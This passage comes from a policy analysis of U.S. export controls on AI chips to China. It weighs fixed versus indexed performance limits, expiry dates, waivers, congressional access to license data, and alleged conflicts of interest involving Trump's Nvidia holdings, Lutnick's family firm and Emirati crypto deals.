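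Congress could instead set the limit by formula, such as 7/12 of the TPP of the best American chip. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit today would also be 21,000.

| December | Ordinary card | Best chip | Fixed limit | Limit by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5,000 | 36,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| 2028 | 9,800 | 70,600 | 21,000 | 41,200 |
| 2030 | 19,200 | 138,300 | 21,000 | 80,700 |
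| 2032 | 37,600 | 271,100 | 21,000 | 158,100 |

The formula never restricts the ordinary card, but by 2030 it would let China buy chips more than twice as powerful as a B200. That might be acceptable if the aim is only to keep China behind. It would be a poor rule if Congress feared some particular military use, because a computer powerful enough to design a weapon in 2026 will still be powerful enough in 2030. In 1999 the Pentagon refused automatic indexing of the computer limits, according to the Arms Control Association. The fixed number falls from 58% of the best chip's performance to 15% in four years, so the control gets tighter without a vote, which some supporters of controls would welcome.

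Neither version solves the clustering problem that GAO described. About 2,280 H200s have the same combined TPP as 1,000 B200s. A per-chip limit makes that computing power more expensive and less convenient for a Chinese buyer, but only a limit on total computing power would cap how much the buyer can get.

### Expiry dates, waivers and reviews

An expiry date limits how long a bad guess by Congress stays in force. In the example, an 18-month ban like the one in the AI OVERWATCH Act would end in June 2028, when the ordinary card would have a TPP of about 8,300 and the limit would still make sense. A five-year law would end in December 2031, about nine months after the card reached the limit, so five years is slightly too long for a fixed number at this rate of improvement. The satellite law had no expiry date, so the manufacturers had to get a repeal through both houses. If it had had one,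 supporters of the control would have had to get an extension through both houses instead.

However, a Chinese buyer can wait for a published expiration date, and supporters of a ban may not have the votes to renew it. Congress could reduce these problems by letting the numerical limit expire but keeping the requirement to have one, so that BIS would have to set a new number.

A waiver would solve the graphics card problem more quickly, because the president could exempt the cards in 2031 without waiting for Congress. But a broad national-interest waiver would also cover Blackwell sales to China. The satellite case is a reason for caution. After the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, Congress banned the launch of American satellites on Chinese rockets but let the president waive the ban in the national interest. Presidents Bush and Clinton did so repeatedly. Clinton approved another Loral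 satellite in February 1998, while the Justice Department was investigating the company over the 1996 crash. Congress could instead limit a chip waiver to consumer products or to buyers outside China.

A waiting period before officials raise a limit does less harm than the computer industry's complaints suggest. Chips that improve 40% a year gain about 6% in 60 days and 18% in 180 days, so officials who start their review early can keep up. Getting them to do the review properly is harder. Presidents wrote their computer reports after deciding to raise the limit, and nothing happened when the analysis was missing. The satellite assessment was more useful because Congress ordered it while considering a change in the law, and legislators read it before deciding. For the Blackwell ban, Congress could ask the Defense Department for a similar assessment by December 2027, six months before the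 18 months run out.

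## Who can check each route

The route determines what outsiders can find out and what they can do about it. Lawmakers had the satellite review before they acted, but they often learn of chip decisions months after BIS makes them.

| | Statute | Regulation | Deal with a company | Deal between leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses | BIS, for the president | The president and the company; BIS issues the license | The two leaders; BIS changes the rule or issues the license |
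| Is the text public? | Yes | Yes, once BIS publishes it | Usually not | Often only each side's summary |
| Does anyone vote? | Every member of Congress | No | No | No, unless it needs Congress or the Senate |
| Who may object beforehand? | Any member; committee chairs most effectively | Other departments; the public, if BIS asks | Other departments, during license review | The president's advisers, if he asks them |
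| Who can reverse it? | Congress, by another law | BIS, or Congress by law | BIS, or Congress by law | Either government, or Congress by law |

Courts can hear constitutional claims about any of these, but ECRA shields most export control decisions from ordinary review.

### Where practice differs from the law

Every member of Congress can vote on a statute, but few ever vote on a chip provision by itself. A committee chair such as Tim Scott, who could have kept the chip measures out of the defense bill, has more influence over them than almost any other member who will vote on the bill.

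Exporters should be able to learn what the law requires by reading the published regulation, but from May 2025 to November 2026 they also had to know which parts BIS had announced it would not enforce. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy normally review BIS's drafts, but Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule.

For company deals, other departments can formally check a license by appealing against it, but the president hears the last appeal. Their right to appeal is of little use if the president has already agreed on terms with the company's chief executive, as Trump did with Jensen Huang over the H20.

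### Who can see the licenses

Section 4820(h) of Title 50, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the government to withhold information from license applications unless the secretary of commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This protects legitimate commercial interests, because an application reveals a company's customers and the size of their orders. But the official responsible for approving a sale also decides whether the public may know about it.

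By law, Commerce must provide license information when the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction requests it, even if the secretary would not otherwise release it. The committee must keep confidential material secret unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released such data in October 2021. The documents showed that in about six months the government had approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for suppliers of Huawei and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers of the chipmaker SMIC. Both Chinese companies were on the Entity List, which many people had considered close to a ban.

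In August 2025, Congress tried to make reporting routine with the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025). The law firm Steptoe describes it as a response to concerns about how BIS was handling licenses and enforcement for China. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, according to Plural Policy's *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*.

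Commerce must now report once a year to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees. For each application, the report must include the applicant, the buyer, a description of the item, its estimated value and the decision. It must also list BIS's checks on how buyers used the goods. Everything except the overall statistics is exempt from public disclosure.

The law would miss most of the sales in this dispute. Its report covers only buyers in countries under a U.S. arms embargo that are also on either the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users. Tencent and Alibaba are on a separate Pentagon list, which does not qualify a buyer for the report. G42 is in Abu Dhabi, so it also falls outside the law, as does a Malaysian data center that rents its chips to Tencent.

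The first report was due by August 19, 2026, subject to available funds. Neither Commerce nor the committees appears to have announced its arrival. Lawmakers got the information on chip sales to China through a request under the older provision, and Brian Mast published it on November 19. The House Foreign Affairs Committee presented the release as an exercise of Mast's own authority and did not mention a vote. The committee also said that the documents include requests by Nvidia to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for its sales to China, but this wording does not assert that they were in fact fronts.

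AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. His percentage is right for approved sales, since Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of about 880,000 chips, but the percentage for shipments may differ. The Commerce Department replied that its January 2026 rule had imposed significant security requirements on applicants, and Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

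The release came almost six months after the last approval it covered. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS had told the same committee that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). His answer was probably accurate, but someone who heard only that would not have guessed that BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips.

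### What investigators have found at BIS

GAO can investigate the executive branch without the majority party's help. Elizabeth Warren asked GAO about the AI Diffusion Rule while her party was in the minority, and GAO's answer embarrassed BIS but didn't change what BIS did.

Congressional investigators have mostly found that BIS is too small for its job. In December 2024, the staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that BIS relied too heavily on companies to police themselves. BIS had about a dozen officers abroad to check on buyers and a budget of about $191 million that year, less than a third of what a 25% tariff on Nvidia's licensed China sales would raise in one quarter. Congress sets that budget, so it shares the blame for weak enforcement.

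BIS has also struggled with its ordinary work. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of license applications were stuck there, and an official said the backlog was the longest in more than thirty years. The delays hurt exporters of harmless goods, whose executives can't appeal directly to the president. They also make it harder to believe that BIS examined the largest chip sales thoroughly, especially if Kessler was pressing his staff to hurry.

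The Commerce Department's inspector general can demand its internal records and is better placed than a congressional committee to establish who delayed a decision. The president can remove inspectors general, but the law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at other departments and agencies without notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

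### The president's Nvidia shares

Under section 208 of Title 18, an executive branch official commits a crime by taking part in a particular matter that affects his own finances, or those of his spouse or minor child. Section 202 excludes the president from this rule, so Trump may own Nvidia shares while deciding what Nvidia may sell. He is still subject to insider trading law and must disclose trades of more than $1,000, normally within 45 days.

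Trump's Nvidia holdings grew from between $615,000 and $1.3 million at the end of 2024 to between $12.5 million and $58 million a year later, according to *Trump's accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reports on a CNBC analysis. The ranges are wide because filers don't have to give exact amounts on the disclosure forms. By August 2026 the stake was worth $13 million to $62 million, according to a Washington Post estimate cited in The Dispute Index's *Trump Nvidia stock* (2026).

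The official filings confirm individual trades. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026) lists a purchase of $1 million to $5 million on February 10, 2026. An official signed for that filing on May 13, about three months later. A reviewer's note on Trump's annual report, also published by the office, records that he paid late fees for transactions he had not reported earlier.

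CNBC counted 103 Nvidia trades between January 2025 and August 2026. News organizations have pointed to several that were made close to the time of a policy decision. NOTUS, a Washington news site, and a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima described the January trades. CNBC reported the others.

| Event | Trades by Trump's accounts | Was the news already public? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025: Trump confirms the 15% deal | Bought $5–25 million of Nvidia a week later | Yes |
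| December 8, 2025: Trump announces H200 sales | Sold up to $1 million four days earlier; bought more the next day | Not at the time of the sale |
| January 13, 2026: BIS opens the way for sales | Bought $500,000 of Nvidia and $50,000–100,000 of AMD on January 6 | The policy was, but not the date or terms of the rule |
| May 13, 2026: Marco Rubio reportedly briefs Trump on Huang's relationship | Sold $500,001–1 million on May 18; made smaller purchases just before and after | No |

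This is weak evidence of insider trading. Someone who knew about the December announcement would have bought beforehand, but the accounts sold. The May sale is more consistent with insider trading, but the purchases around it are not, and Trump denies that anyone briefed him. The accounts traded Nvidia 103 times in about 87 weeks, so some trades would fall near almost any announcement by chance.

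The White House says that outside institutions manage the accounts using computer models that copy stock indexes, and that neither Trump nor his family has any say in the trades. The volume and breadth of the trading point to automated processes, according to Fortune (2026), which supports part of this account. CNBC counted more than 21,000 trades for 2025.

Trump's son Eric went further, writing that the family's assets were in a "blind trust" and in broad market indexes. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, called this "outright lies" and pointed to the individual Nvidia trades in the filings. Moneywise notes that an index fund would appear as a single line. Beyer is right about the blind trust, because the owner of a blind trust doesn't know what it holds, and Trump signs reports that list his holdings. But the individual trades don't disprove the White House's account, since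 a manager can copy an index by buying each stock in it.

Owning the shares is a more serious problem than trading them. Ethics officials told the Associated Press that just knowing what he owns could affect a president's decisions, according to The Washington Times (2026). Trump's influence over Nvidia's share price became clear on November 23, 2026, when the board reinstated Huang and the shares rose more than 30%. "I made the deal," Trump said of his talks with board members, according to ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026).

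If Trump's accounts still held what the Post estimated they held in August, that day's rise was worth very roughly $3 million to $15 million to him. Most of the rise only recovered what the shares had lost since Huang resigned. ABC News notes that Nvidia is a common holding and a small part of Trump's portfolio. None of this shows that he intervened for the money, and he had long supported Huang publicly, but he could have avoided the question by selling the shares.

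### The ballroom and the Emirati crypto deals

Huang confirmed in October 2025 that Nvidia had contributed to Trump's new White House ballroom, but the company did not disclose the amount. Less than two months later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. Trump defends the project by saying that private donors are sparing taxpayers the cost. The government will own the ballroom, so the donation didn't enrich him in the way that shares can. But the H200 decision was worth a great deal to Nvidia, and a company with a request before the president has an obvious reason to help pay for something he wants.

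The Emirati case involves much larger sums. In May 2025 an investment firm controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, committed $2 billion in a transaction involving World Liberty Financial, a crypto company tied to the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. Two weeks later the White House approved the arrangement to give the UAE advanced chips, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation. Tahnoon also chairs G42, one of the intended buyers.

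Tahnoon's firm, MGX, used $2 billion of World Liberty's dollar-backed digital currency to buy a stake in Binance, a crypto exchange. World Liberty could then invest the dollars behind the currency and keep the interest, which at 4% would be $80 million a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that, days before Trump's inauguration in 2025, a company backed by Tahnoon had also agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million.

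The Times found that some of the same people were negotiating over the crypto transaction and the chips at the same time, but it found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the sale of the stake, and the White House said that Trump's children manage his assets. These replies address who negotiated the deals, but the president's family profits from them regardless of who did the negotiating.

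The Constitution bars federal officeholders from accepting payments from foreign governments without Congress's consent. It is unclear whether business deals like these count, and lawsuits over Trump's hotels in his first term ended without the Supreme Court ruling on that question.

### Lutnick's family firm

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, unlike the president, is subject to section 208. He led the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald until February 2025 and then transferred his stake to trusts for his adult children. His son Brandon now chairs the firm. Section 208, a criminal statute, covers the financial interests of minor children but not adult ones, so it probably stopped applying to Cantor's profits after the transfer.

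In a letter to Brandon Lutnick, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that Cantor reportedly held more than 3.5 million Nvidia shares, worth over $1.3 billion, when his father took office. Nvidia traded at about $135 a share that month, so the shares would have been worth only about $470 million, and the larger figure may include options or other holdings. According to the letter, Cantor then cut its Nvidia holdings by about 49% while officials were looking into Huang's relationship with Alice Huang.

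The Democrats asked whether Commerce Secretary Lutnick had compromised national security to make money for his family. They cited reports that he had kept Megaspeed off the Entity List and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the officials who blamed him. The Commerce Department answered that Lutnick had divested and followed his ethics agreement, and Cantor called the claims inaccurate, according to The Dispute Index's *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia* (2026).

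If Bessent's account is right, practice had departed far from the rules. The Entity List committee adds companies by majority vote, so one secretary should not be able to block an addition. Either the other departments did not force a vote or they lacked a majority. Bessent also had a reason to shift blame, because Treasury sometimes sits on that committee.

The Malaysian case is better documented. Bitdeer, a Singaporean company, is building a data center called A201 in the state of Johor and plans to fill it with Nvidia servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Cantor acted as a sales agent when Bitdeer offered up to $1 billion in shares in 2026, according to Stanciuc. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick pushed for ease in curbs on US AI chips rule* (2026) reports that a single source told The New York Times that A201 would supply computing power to Tencent. Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick's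 Chip Rules Could Boost Family Business* (2026) quotes the Times calling the setup "legal and profitable".

The Times also reported that Lutnick had pushed to weaken the remote access rule. Hindustan Times added in its headline that he did so to benefit the family business, which is an inference about his motive. He might have wanted a looser rule for the reason Nvidia gives, that strict controls drive customers to Chinese suppliers. If he did want a weaker rule, he lost control of it, since officials outside his department wrote it.

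Lutnick may still have a say over A201. Its budget would buy far more computing power than the rule lets an operator provide to Chinese customers without a license, so its suppliers would need a license from his department unless Tencent used the chips only for exempt work, such as recommending videos. Under a federal ethics regulation, officials should consider stepping aside when a reasonable person would question their impartiality, but a department can authorize them to take part. Lutnick already received one exemption when he took office, according to Bluewin's *A case of nepotism?*.

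### Is legislation cleaner?

Members of Congress have some of the same conflicts. Section 202 excludes them from the criminal statute along with the president. They may own and trade shares in the companies they regulate if they report the trades on the same 45-day schedule.

In July 2022, for example, the husband of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, sold 25,000 Nvidia shares worth about $4 million two days before the House passed a law subsidizing the chip industry. He had increased his holding weeks earlier. Pelosi's office said that she owned no stocks and that he had sold at a loss to end false reports about the trade. One representative has only one vote of 435, but a Speaker or a committee chair can decide whether a bill gets a vote.

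Companies also spend heavily to influence Congress. Nvidia reported spending $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and several million dollars in 2025, when it was fighting the GAIN AI Act. That is still modest for a technology company. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024. Amazon also spent far more than Nvidia and supported the act, but it did not become law.

The totals leave out Huang's personal contact with Trump, which may have been Nvidia's best asset. A chief executive who spends a small part of his time lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist. CNBC counted at least 15 times that the two men met or appeared together after Trump returned to office.

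Campaign money comes from both sides of the chip debate. Leading the Future, a political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced more than $100 million in funding in 2025, mainly to oppose state regulation of AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports chip export controls, among other policies. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in those controls, though it may also have other reasons to support them.

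The size of the defense bill makes it easier to hide a favor in it. House leaders hoped to pass the bill within days of releasing it, but a member reading at two minutes a page would need 133 hours to finish its 4,000 pages. The chip measures are better known than most of the bill because committees had debated versions of them in public since the spring. But negotiators changed the terms in private, and nobody has to disclose who asked for an 18-month ban instead of a two-year one.

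Legislation is therefore subject to private influence, but it is easier to examine. Anyone can compare the drafts of the AI OVERWATCH Act and see what Congress removed. People outside the government can't do this for the license that lets Tencent buy 150,000 chips, and the public knows the number only because Mast released it.

A ban passed by Congress would also increase the number of people a company has to persuade. Nvidia can now keep its sales legal with the help of the president and a few committee chairs in Congress who are willing to block a bill. To lift a ban early, it would need majorities in both houses, and the same chairs could block the repeal, so the support of a few chairs would no longer be enough.

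### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control of the committees in January 2027. Warren is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, and Gregory Meeks the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The Democrats who wrote to Cantor could only ask for answers, but as chairs they could issue subpoenas.

Control of the committees will matter more for publishing license data than for getting access to it. The senior minority member could already request the data, but the full committee, and so its majority, decides whether to publish it. The new chairs can decide which chip bills get a vote, hold public hearings with Kessler and Lutnick, and propose more money for BIS. If Lutnick leaves, a Democratic Senate will have to confirm his successor. White House officials were already discussing whether to push him out in November, according to The Korea Times'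 *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

They cannot stop BIS from issuing a license, or make Trump sell his shares, without passing a law that he can veto. Republicans will have enough votes to sustain a veto and, in the Senate, to block most bills before they reach him.

Officials can also resist subpoenas. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. A dispute of that length beginning in January 2027 would outlast Trump's term. Nvidia and Cantor are private companies and cannot claim executive privilege, so the committees may get answers from them sooner than from the Commerce Department.
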